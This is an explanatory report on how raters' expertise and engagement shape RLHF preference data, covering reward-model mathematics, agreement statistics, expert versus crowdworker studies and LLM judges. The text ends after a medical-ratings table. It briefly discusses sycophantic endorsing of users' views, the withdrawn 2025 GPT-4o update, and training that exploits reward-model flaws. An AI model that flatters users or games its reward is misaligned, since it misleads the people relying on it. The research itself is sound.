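# How rater expertise and engagement shift the preferences captured in feedback data

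## How human judgments become training data, and who supplies them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of existing writing. After this stage it can continue almost any passage, but it answers questions unreliably and readily reproduces whatever was bad in its sources. Developers therefore train it further, partly on human judgments in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same question. Records of these choices are called preference data. The people who choose are called raters or annotators, and the best-known method for learning from their choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

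Developers rely on comparisons because people find them easy to make. Most readers can say which of two explanations is clearer, though few could define clarity or write the ideal explanation. But a comparison reflects only what the rater noticed and cared about. A pharmacist and someone without medical training may notice different things in the same two answers about a medicine, so the developer's choice of rater may change the resulting model.

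### From one click to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model whether they can safely take ibuprofen for back pain while on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model produces two answers. Answer A is long, friendly and neatly laid out, and recommends taking the tablets with food. Answer B is two plain sentences explaining that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and that a pharmacist can suggest another painkiller. A rater reads both and clicks on one. The question, the two answers and the click make up one item of preference data.

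Developers collect these comparisons in bulk. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, reports more than a million comparisons by people applying the company's guidelines. When several people judge the same pair, the developer also has to decide how to combine their judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats this as a separate step, in which a developer may keep only the majority's choice or pass on the percentage of raters who chose each answer.

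Even a million clicks cover only a sliver of what a model might write. Developers therefore use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how raters would judge answers that no rater has seen. Engineers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that picks the next word with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the clicks:

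P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a difference of 0 and a probability of one half. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

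*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, explains how a reward model learns its scores. Each recorded choice carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a rater who picked A and 1.31 for one who picked B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty. For a single pair of answers, the average is lowest when the predicted probability of A equals the share of raters who chose A.

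If 73 out of 100 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks through an online platform) pick the friendly answer about ibuprofen, the gap between the scores settles near 1. If only 27 out of 100 pharmacists pick it, the gap settles near −1, and the reward model ranks the warning first. These numbers are invented, but the formula really does have no term for who made each choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that it implicitly treats all raters as having the same underlying preferences, which is false when a developer pools groups that judge differently.

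The last stage trains the language model. The model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training can otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model and produce answers that score well but that no rater would like. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, leaves out the separate reward model. It scores each answer by how much more probable training has made it than it was in the starting model, then fits these scores to the raters' clicks with the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it depends just as much on who the raters are and how they judge.

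RLHF is now only one part of the later stages of training. Lambert says it mainly contributes style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while another kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Language models also supply some of the comparisons in place of people. According to Lambert, academic work finds that this synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data, but the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers then combine different reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. This mixing can therefore weaken or amplify the effect of one rater group's unusual preferences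 on the finished model.

### The pools in use

Ordinary users give feedback while using a chatbot for something else, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choosing between two answers shown side by side. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the model Claude Opus 5, chats on which users leave feedback through such buttons may also be used for training. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer on its own, so it does not fit the two-answer formula directly. Unlike everyone else in this list, users know what they wanted when they asked, but nobody selected them or told them what to look for.

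Crowdworkers are usually lay raters, meaning they have no professional knowledge of the subject they are judging. They remain part of current practice. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Trained contractors do similar work under closer supervision. In Lambert's account, a laboratory and a data company agree on long written instructions that include priorities and awkward cases. The data arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, so the laboratory expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. A small contract of this kind costs around half a million dollars. Lambert adds that "professional workforces" now generate the datasets for the most popular models.

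Domain experts are people with professional training in the subject, such as physicians judging medical answers or programmers judging code. They are scarcer than raters without that training, and Lambert notes that buyers must book work in mathematical reasoning or coding weeks ahead. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "experienced professionals" who helped create data representing real office work. OpenAI does not specify whether they compared answers or wrote them, and only comparisons would be preference data.

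A laboratory's own researchers supply the fewest labels but can have a disproportionate influence on the data. They may write the instructions and, as Coyne describes, supply the reference answers, or gold labels, that a developer uses to check other raters' work. If a company drops raters who often disagree with the gold labels, the preferences of a few employees shape the whole dataset. Anthropic may also train on data derived from its employees' use of internal models. The OpenAI staff who try out each new model before launch review a finished candidate and do not label its training data.

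These groups overlap. A crowdworker who passes a qualification test and stays for a year has become a trained rater, and a physician may also be one of a chatbot's heaviest users. Neither company's disclosure gives the share of comparisons from each group.

### What "expertise" and "engagement" can mean

In this field, "expert" can mean at least three different things, the most familiar being someone with subject knowledge. This knowledge changes a label when raters need it to see the difference that decides between two answers, such as whether one overlooks the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. It should matter much less when they compare two versions of a birthday greeting.

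Training on the rating task is different from expertise in the subject. A trained rater has learned what the instructions mean by "helpful", how to weigh a factual error against a rude tone, and what to do when both answers are bad. Such a rater may know nothing about blood thinners but may have learned to look up medical claims before choosing an answer, or to mark down advice that comes without a caution. The training could also move labels away from what users want, if the instructions reward caution where users would prefer a direct answer.

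Experience with AI systems could also change a rater's judgments. Someone who uses chatbots every day has seen confident falsehoods and stock phrases many times, and may distrust a polished answer that would impress a newcomer. Regular use might also have the opposite effect, if the rater has come to expect bullet points and misses them when they are absent.

Engagement, meaning how much a person puts into the work, also has separate parts. One is effort per judgment, the time and attention a rater gives each comparison. A hurried rater is likely to judge by length, layout and tone, which are visible at a glance, because checking whether a claim is true can take minutes. Raters paid by the task have a reason to hurry. A careful lay rater with a search engine might well label the ibuprofen pair better than a pharmacist rating between two customers.

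The number of judgments a rater supplies matters mainly because it determines how much that rater's taste influences the reward model. Each judgment normally counts once in training, so a person who supplies 5,000 judgments counts for as much as 1,000 people who supply five each. Volume could also change the judgments themselves, if a rater on the four-hundredth comparison of the day has started to rely on shortcuts.

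Raters' judgments can change the longer they do the work. Over months, corrections may bring their judgments closer to the instructions, and reading similar answers may make a once-pleasing phrase tiresome. Lambert's list of the field's open questions includes whether repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences and whether professional raters follow their instructions or "their innate values".

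This complicates comparisons between groups of raters. A physician on a one-week contract with a data company has deep subject knowledge but hardly any practice in rating, while a long-serving contractor may have plenty of practice but little knowledge of medicine. The two may also differ in their pay, available time and instructions, so medical knowledge is only one possible explanation when their labels differ.

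### Why two raters disagree

When a pharmacist and a passer-by prefer different answers about ibuprofen, one of them may have made an error. The passer-by who prefers the friendly answer presumably wants to avoid bleeding and would choose differently if told about the drug interaction. That error comes from ignorance. Errors can also come from a lapse of attention, which can happen to the pharmacist as well.

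Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Given two accurate answers, one rater prefers the full explanation and another the short one, and no additional fact would settle the disagreement. Some apparent differences in preference come from the wording of the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater is consistent but answers a different question, so clearer instructions might remove their disagreement, though they would not remove a real difference in taste.

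At least one of the raters may also have had no settled view. The interface requires a choice even when the rater finds two answers equally good or has never considered the topic, and the choice may then depend on the order of the answers or on whatever came to mind first.

Asking the same person again only partly helps to tell these cases apart. A lapse of attention should often disappear on a second reading, and a choice with no view behind it may flip. A stable preference will persist, but so will an error that rests on ignorance, so the passer-by will pick the dangerous answer again. To distinguish such an error from a preference, a researcher needs evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as a check of the facts or the raters' own reasons.

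### Measuring agreement between raters and between pools

Percentages of agreement can flatter, because two people who click at random still agree about half the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers shown side by side and make the same choice in 80 of them. One rater picked the left answer 60 times and the other 50 times. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked left in 30% of pairs (0.6 × 0.5) and right in 20% (0.4 × 0.5). Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

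The same 80% agreement can be worse than chance. If two raters each label 90% of answers "safe", they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is −0.11. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two raters. None of these measures shows whether the raters are right, since two crowdworkers agree perfectly if the neat layout misleads them both into the same wrong judgment about ibuprofen.

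A disagreement between one pharmacist and one crowdworker does not show that the two groups differ, since pharmacists also disagree with each other. Showing a difference requires comparing agreement between the groups with agreement within each group. If pharmacists agree with crowdworkers about as often as with each other, replacing one group with the other would mostly just change the random variation in the judgments.

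If the groups do differ systematically, the direction of the difference matters as much as its size. Scattered disagreements partly cancel out over thousands of records, but a shared preference for long or cautious answers adds up. That preference may still not affect the people who use the finished model, because the reward model may not learn it or the other training signals may outweigh it.

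## How often experts and crowdworkers disagree about the same answers

Comparing experts with crowdworkers requires judgments from both groups on the same answers and a record of who gave each judgment. Few datasets have both. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) considered four datasets and had to drop two. PRISM has only one rater per conversation, and the public release of HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of the raters.

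### An early check of crowd votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. To see whether these votes could be trusted, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, sampled 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom they call experts, judged the same answers blind, checking facts with a search engine and taking three to five minutes over each contest.

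In contests against GPT-3.5-Turbo, visitors agreed with the two experts 74% and 83% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). In contests against Llama, the experts agreed with each other 90% of the time, but visitors agreed with them only 73% and 78% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

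That may be right, but the students differed from the visitors in effort as well as education, and they were not specialists in the topics the visitors asked about. Carelessness alone would produce similar results. The experts thought GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama in 87% and 89% of contests, and the visitors in 81%. If the visitors had exactly the experts' preferences but one in eleven of their votes was flipped at random, a win rate of 88% would fall to 81%.

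### Two crowdworkers and two experts on every pair

MultiPref, a 2024 preference dataset, allows a more direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, choosing a tie or a slight or clear preference for one answer.

"Expert" has a fairly weak meaning here. MultiPref's creators chose experts by education, such as a bachelor's or graduate degree. A degree does not guarantee knowledge of the particular question, so the two groups probably differ much less in knowledge than a pharmacist and a passer-by do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which published the individual judgments, reports that all the raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. It counts 189 raters, while *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann,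 Keim and colleagues, 2025) counts 227. By either count, the average rater supplied around 200 judgments.

Zhang and colleagues found that raters had opposing preferences in about 39% of comparisons, excluding those where every rater had at most a slight preference. Agreement across all the raters was low, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.27. The researchers examined a sample of the disagreements by hand and traced 38% to the length of the answers, 20% to formatting, 20% to ambiguous requests and only 14% to factual errors and other defects, though a disagreement could have several causes. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53.

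Zhang and colleagues treated the four raters as one group, so their analysis doesn't show whether the experts tended to take one side and the crowdworkers the other. Jha separated the groups, but each group had only two raters, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons. Jha does not define disagreement, but the analysis reduces the five-point scale to three labels (A, B or tie), so the figure most likely counts every comparison on which the experts' labels differed. Some of these disagreements are mild, with one expert choosing A and the other calling a tie. Still, two people choosing among three labels at random would agree a third of the time, and the experts agreed only about half the time. This contradicts the assumption by MultiPref's creators that there was "no variability in intra-group annotators".

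Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 comparisons, 27.6% of the total, where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' in 23.6% of these comparisons. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2%, which is called a winner reversal. One group preferred an answer and the other called a tie in the remaining 14.4%.

The reversal rate depends heavily on how split groups are counted. If a split group counts as a tie, the same roughly 265 reversals behind the 9.2% figure make up 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons. If a split group counts as choosing A whenever one member did, the rate rises to 29.8%, because one person's vote is enough to turn many comparisons into reversals. The 9.2% figure doesn't depend on how split groups are counted, but Jha calls it a floor, since comparisons on which raters within each group agree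 are presumably easier than the rest.

### How many reversals chance would produce

Even so, 9.2% does not establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose there is only one population of raters. Each independently picks A with probability p and B with probability q = 1 − p, and nobody calls a tie. Two raters both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability q², so two pairs of raters are each unanimous with probability (p² + q²)². They are unanimous for opposite answers with probability 2p²q². Among comparisons where both pairs are unanimous, the share of reversals is therefore:

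reversal rate = 2p²q² / (p² + q²)²

If p is the share of people who favour the same answer, the expected reversal rate is 11% at p = 0.8, which is more than Jha found. It is 2% at p = 0.9 and 26% at p = 0.7. So we would expect a reversal rate near 9% from two pairs of people drawn from the same crowd if about 80% of them favoured the same answer.

Allowing for ties brings the results closer to Jha's. If each rater picked the more popular answer with probability 0.65, called a tie with probability 0.19 and picked the less popular answer with probability 0.16, two raters would disagree on 51.6% of comparisons, against 50.1% in Jha's data. Where both pairs of raters were unanimous, the pairs' labels would differ in 23.0% of comparisons, against Jha's 23.6%, and they would pick opposite winners in 9.2%, the same as Jha's figure.

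The example shows that all of Jha's headline figures could arise without any difference between experts and crowdworkers. The groups may still differ, though. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and it is easy to choose three probabilities that fit three numbers.

A better test would use the comparisons on which two of the four raters chose A and the other two chose B. If expertise made no difference, the two experts would agree with each other in one third of these cases, since each expert would be equally likely to side with any of the other three raters. The 265 or so reversals are the cases where the experts agreed with each other. Chance could account for all of them if the experts took opposite sides in about 530 other even splits, but the groups would clearly differ if there were only 200 such splits. MultiPref contains the judgments needed for this count, but Jha does not report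 the count.

Another option is to set agreement between the groups against agreement within them, as explained earlier. For a given comparison, let e_k be the probability that an expert gives label k and c_k the probability that a crowdworker does. Then, on average:

(expert–expert agreement + crowd–crowd agreement) / 2 − expert–crowd agreement = ½ Σ (e_k − c_k)²

The right-hand side is zero if the two groups give each label equally often and positive otherwise. Jha reports how often experts agreed with each other but not the other two rates.

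### The same test on MT-Bench

Another dataset, MT-Bench, does have all three rates. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) put its 80 questions, each with a follow-up, to six models. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers, and also voted on some themselves. Jha compared the team's votes with the recruits' on the 246 items where neither group was split. The labels differed on 30.5% and the winners reversed on 8.5%, which looks very similar to the MultiPref result.

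Zheng and colleagues report how often people agreed within and between these groups:

| Votes compared | Author–author | Recruit–recruit | Average within groups | Author–recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties excluded | 87% | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| Follow-up, ties excluded | 87% | 82% | 84.5% | 86% |
| First question, ties included | 69% | 63% | 66% | 65% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 67% | 67% | 67% | 68% |

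Agreement between the groups is about the same as agreement within them, and slightly higher on the follow-up questions. The author–author rates are based on only 31 votes excluding ties and 49 including them, so they could easily be off by several points. But there is no evidence here that authors and recruits had different preferences, even though they preferred opposite answers almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did. Both MT-Bench groups were highly educated, so the comparison is of little use for judging lay raters.

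If experts and crowdworkers do differ, MultiPref could also help show in what direction. Kaufmann and colleagues report that its raters also recorded which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave reasons. Jha compares only the overall labels.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers and trained experts scored how empathic messages were. Agreement between the groups was low, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33. The crowdworkers gave consistently higher scores across several rating schemes, which random mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce. However, the raters scored single messages rather than comparing them, and a group that scores everything higher could still rank any two messages in the same order as the experts.

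### Why the ranking of six models did not change

Researchers often use preference data to rank models by how often their answers win. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models once from the experts' labels and once from the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times. The six models in MT-Bench also kept their order when Jha switched between the authors' labels and the recruits'.

This can happen because reversals partly cancel, and only the remaining imbalance affects the ranking. Suppose that replacing experts with crowdworkers reverses 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons. The model's win rate stays the same if it gains 46 wins and loses 46, but rises by two percentage points if it gains 56 and loses 36.

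In MultiPref, the changes in win rate ranged from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.9. These changes are better evidence than the reversals that the two groups really differ. If each model appears in about 3,490 comparisons and a tie counts as half a win, chance disagreement at the rate Jha observed should produce changes of only about one point. The observed changes are larger, which weakly suggests that experts and crowdworkers favour slightly different models. However, this rough calculation treats all judgments as independent, and a few raters with strong tastes and 200 judgments each could also have produced changes this large.

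A change of this size is more likely to alter the order when the models' scores are close. From top to bottom, the gaps between neighbours in Jha's ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Two neighbours swap only if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that such relative changes have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which gives the closest pair a 38% chance of swapping, although they did not swap in this case.

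More models would mean smaller gaps between them. If the six models were evenly spaced over their range of about 20 points, neighbours would be 4 points apart. Ten models over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, and twenty would be 1.1 points apart. Jha calculates that, with this spacing, changing the rater pool would change at least one model's rank with probability 0.28 for six models, 0.86 for ten and 0.9997 for twenty. The probability is so high for twenty models because each of the nineteen pairs of neighbours has roughly a one-in-three chance of swapping.

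Jha supports these estimates with a resampling test, which repeatedly draws a random selection of the real comparisons and recalculates both rankings. At least one model moved in 28% of the draws, which matches the estimate for six evenly spaced models. The match is limited support because the real models are not evenly spaced, and a whole ranking cannot be more stable than its closest pair, which Jha gives a 38% chance of swapping. The 28% and 38% figures measure different things, because the test keeps these raters' judgments, whereas the 38% allows for new changes of a typical size.

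The exact probabilities are therefore doubtful, but larger rankings are still more likely to contain swaps under any reasonable assumption, because they fit more models into the same range. Some of those swaps would also occur between two experts' rankings. A swap between neighbours on a list of twenty may matter very little to anyone choosing a model.

Even when experts and crowdworkers rank models the same way, their disagreements about individual answers matter for training a reward model, because it learns from individual comparisons. If crowdworkers prefer the dangerous advice about ibuprofen and experts prefer a worse poem, the two disagreements may cancel out in a model's win rate, but the reward model will still learn from both.

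### Which group LLM judges resemble

An LLM judge is a language model that compares answers in place of a person. Developers usually check one by measuring how often it agrees with human raters, and the result may depend on which raters they ask.

Jha gave 2,500 MultiPref comparisons to each of three judge models, two from Qwen and one from Google. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, and none of the confidence intervals for these differences included zero. The judge with the largest difference agreed with the crowdworkers 53.8% of the time and with the experts 46.9% of the time.

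These figures exclude comparisons on which a judge's choice changed when the answers swapped places. Swapping the answers reversed the judges' preferences in 45%, 24% and 24% of cases. In the main analysis, which Jha chose in advance and which includes all the comparisons, the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points. They remain in the same direction, but two of the three are compatible with zero.

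One possible explanation is that the crowdworkers were simply more consistent. Suppose that experts, crowdworkers and the judge all tend towards the same answer, and that they choose it with probabilities e, c and j. With no ties and independent errors, the judge's agreement with the crowdworkers exceeds its agreement with the experts by:

(2j − 1) × (c − e)

If the judge and the experts choose the popular answer 75% of the time and the crowdworkers choose it 85% of the time, the judge agrees with the crowdworkers in 67.5% of cases and with the experts in 62.5%. This five-point gap is about the size of the one Jha found, although nobody in the example has distinctive lay or expert preferences.

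Jha considered a similar explanation, that noisy labels caused the gap, and withdrew it. If it were right, more reliable judges should show larger gaps, but the judge most affected by the order of the answers had the largest gap and the judge least affected had the smallest. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Jha measured the gaps after removing the comparisons on which a judge had been inconsistent. On the remaining comparisons, the judge most affected by order agreed best with both groups of humans, so the noise explanation predicts that this judge would show the largest gap. The pattern also disappears in Jha's main analysis. How often the crowdworkers agreed with each other would be much more informative.

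Jha also suggests that the judges may have learned lay preferences in training, if their developers relied on crowdworkers for preference data. Nobody has tested this on the three judges, and Jha had no information about their training data. Judges and crowdworkers could also agree because both favor surface features such as length. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested model judges for this preference by adding a reworded copy of each list, with no new information, to 23 answers that contained lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answers 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time, so the preference can vary widely between judges.

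In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap when the experts were registered dietitians and clinical psychologists. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and collected an answer to each from both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten dietitians and ten psychologists chose the better answers in their own fields, as did ten lay users per field recruited through Prolific. GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, but with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields.

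The experts' reasons suggest that some of this gap reflects real disagreement. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and several psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a patient. GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice and treated more detail as greater clarity. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four points in each field and lowered its agreement with lay users by the same amount.

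But the study is small. GPT-4's overall agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25 questions. If so, the gap between experts and lay users is four questions in dietetics and five in mental health, and the expert instruction changed agreement by only one question. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference (p < 0.0001), but ten people's answers to the same question are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. If the lay users agreed with each other more often than that, their consistency alone would explain part of GPT-4's higher agreement with them.

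Other studies point the opposite way. In Chatbot Arena's early check, GPT-4 agreed slightly more with the experts (76% to 81%) than with the visitors (just under 76%). In the empathy research, too, crowdworkers gave higher scores than both the experts and the LLM judges. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models and crowdworkers with the human coders on tasks from 14 papers. The models agreed with the coders better than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14, and average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers. This does not strictly contradict Jha, since a model could agree with the coders more than the crowdworkers do and still agree most with the crowdworkers.

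In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied two LLM judges on 1,600 news summaries that experts and crowdworkers had already scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers had scored the four qualities almost interchangeably, while the experts had distinguished between them. The judges resembled the experts in that they had a different pattern of internal activity for each quality. Their scores agreed moderately with the experts' on every quality except fluency, where both the judges and the crowdworkers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The wording of the instructions may partly explain the judges' result on fluency.

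The kind of judgment requested may explain some of the conflict. Jha and Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was better overall, which leaves a judge free to reward length or polish. In *PRBench* (2025), LLM judges instead marked whether answers to professional questions met each criterion in a list written by experts. Two of the three judges agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other (kappas of 0.60 and 0.61, compared with 0.59 between experts). Asking about a specific quality is probably not enough to produce this level of agreement, since GPT-4 and the dietitians agreed only 56% of the time when Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was more accurate. The *PRBench* criteria leave judges much less to decide, because experts have already specified what a good answer should contain.

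## Errors and risks that lay raters do not notice

Agreement rates do not show which kinds of answers lay raters and experts each prefer when they disagree. This matters most when one answer contains an error or a risk that a lay rater cannot recognize, such as the friendly advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin.

### How an unnoticed error earns a reward

Suppose that one of two answers is correct and the other contains an error. A rater notices the error with probability d and then picks the correct answer. A rater who misses it decides by surface features such as length, fluency or confidence. If those features favour the correct answer with probability f, then:

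P(correct answer chosen) = d + (1 − d) × f

In the ibuprofen example, the friendly layout draws people towards the wrong answer, so f might be 0.4. If no rater knows about the drug interaction, d is 0 and 40% choose the warning. If two-thirds know, 80% choose it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the warning scores 0.41 below the dangerous advice in the first case and 1.39 above it in the second. A reward model trained on the first group's choices would therefore rank the dangerous advice first, while one trained on the second group's would rank the warning first.

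The votes split evenly when d, the share of raters who notice the error, equals (0.5 − f) / (1 − f), where f is the share of the other raters who choose the warning anyway. For f = 0.4, this is about 0.17, and training rewards the error when d is lower. If one rater in ten knows about the interaction, 46% of votes go to the warning, compared with 52% if one in five knows. So lay raters can know far less than pharmacists and still train the model to give the warning. But if the wrong answer looks so good that f is only 0.2, nearly four raters in ten have to notice the error for the warning to win.

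When f is one half, an unnoticed error does no systematic harm, because raters who miss it choose at random and any rater who notices it tips the votes towards the correct answer. The case against lay raters therefore requires evidence both that they miss errors and that the wrong answers look better to them. Most studies measure only one of these. The formula leaves out raters who wrongly suspect a correct answer and those who notice an error but prefer the answer anyway.

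### Emotional support that takes the user's side

Emotional support is hard for lay raters to judge because a risky answer can sound as kind as a good one. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post once in its default manner, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers looked for three behaviours. Soothing means comforting the writer, and reframing means offering another way to see the situation. Endorsing means adopting the writer's view of who is to blame or what someone else intended, for instance by stating as fact that a partner doesn't care. Endorsing can be appropriate if someone really did treat the writer unfairly, but it can also amount to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

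Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 8,930 of the answers. The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the default, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations respectively. The friend endorsed more (+0.21) and reframed less (−0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (−0.10) and reframed more (+0.22).

People judged a much smaller set of 90 answers to 30 posts. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of these answers without knowing which persona had produced them. On Prolific, 94 American adults each read one post and its three answers. They marked which behaviours were present and how strong they were, then rated each answer's helpfulness and desirability. Each answer received about three lay ratings. Agreement between the different raters was as follows:

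| Ratings compared | Number | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Claude | 89 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expert average and Qwen | 59 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Expert average and Claude | 60 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Expert and expert | 60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay and lay | 306 pairs | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and expert average | 60 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
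| Lay average and Qwen | 89 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and Claude | 90 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The figures are weighted kappas, except in the lay–lay row, which gives intraclass correlations. These measure how much of the variation in single ratings comes from the answers rather than from the raters. The lay–lay figure of 0.08 for endorsing means that one lay rater's score barely predicts another's.

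The experts had trouble with endorsing too. The kappa for their agreement was 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), so the standard against which Chi and colleagues measured the lay raters is unreliable. They therefore counted only the cases where both experts agreed that a behaviour was present or absent. A majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of the 30 confirmed instances of endorsing, or 60% (confidence interval 42% to 75%). When both experts said endorsing was absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time (the specificity).

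Lay majorities caught 60% of the confirmed instances of endorsing, 67% of reframing and 86% of soothing. They also marked these behaviours in 14%, 20% and 41% of the cases where they were absent. The difference between the two rates is a fairer measure of how well they told presence from absence, and it was 46 percentage points for endorsing, 47 for reframing and 45 for soothing. The lay majorities were therefore about equally good at detecting all three, but marked endorsing less readily. They still missed many instances, even though they had a list of behaviours to look for. A rater who only has to pick the better answer would probably miss more.

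The lay raters also found the personas similarly helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the default 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. The friend and therapist scores were equivalent within the half-point margin that Chi and colleagues had set in advance. The researchers infer that helpfulness ratings can hide important differences in behaviour.

These errors don't show up in the ratings, but not necessarily because raters fail to notice or care. In the full set of answers, the friend persona stated the writer's interpretation as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist persona did. Even if every rater noticed this and took off a whole point for it, the friend's average would fall by only 0.13 points relative to the therapist's. The study could not distinguish a penalty that small from zero, unless the gap between the personas was much larger in the 30 selected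 posts.

Either way, training on these helpfulness ratings would barely encourage or discourage endorsing, because f in the formula is close to one half. The model would largely keep whatever tendency it already had to take the user's side. People who rate answers to their own complaints may enjoy agreement more than these onlookers did, a possibility raised by the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Chi and colleagues did not test this or measure whether endorsing harmed anyone.

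### Medical answers that laypeople trust

In medicine, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, collected 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people consult doctors. Three models answered each question, and five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The two groups rated different qualities:

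| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

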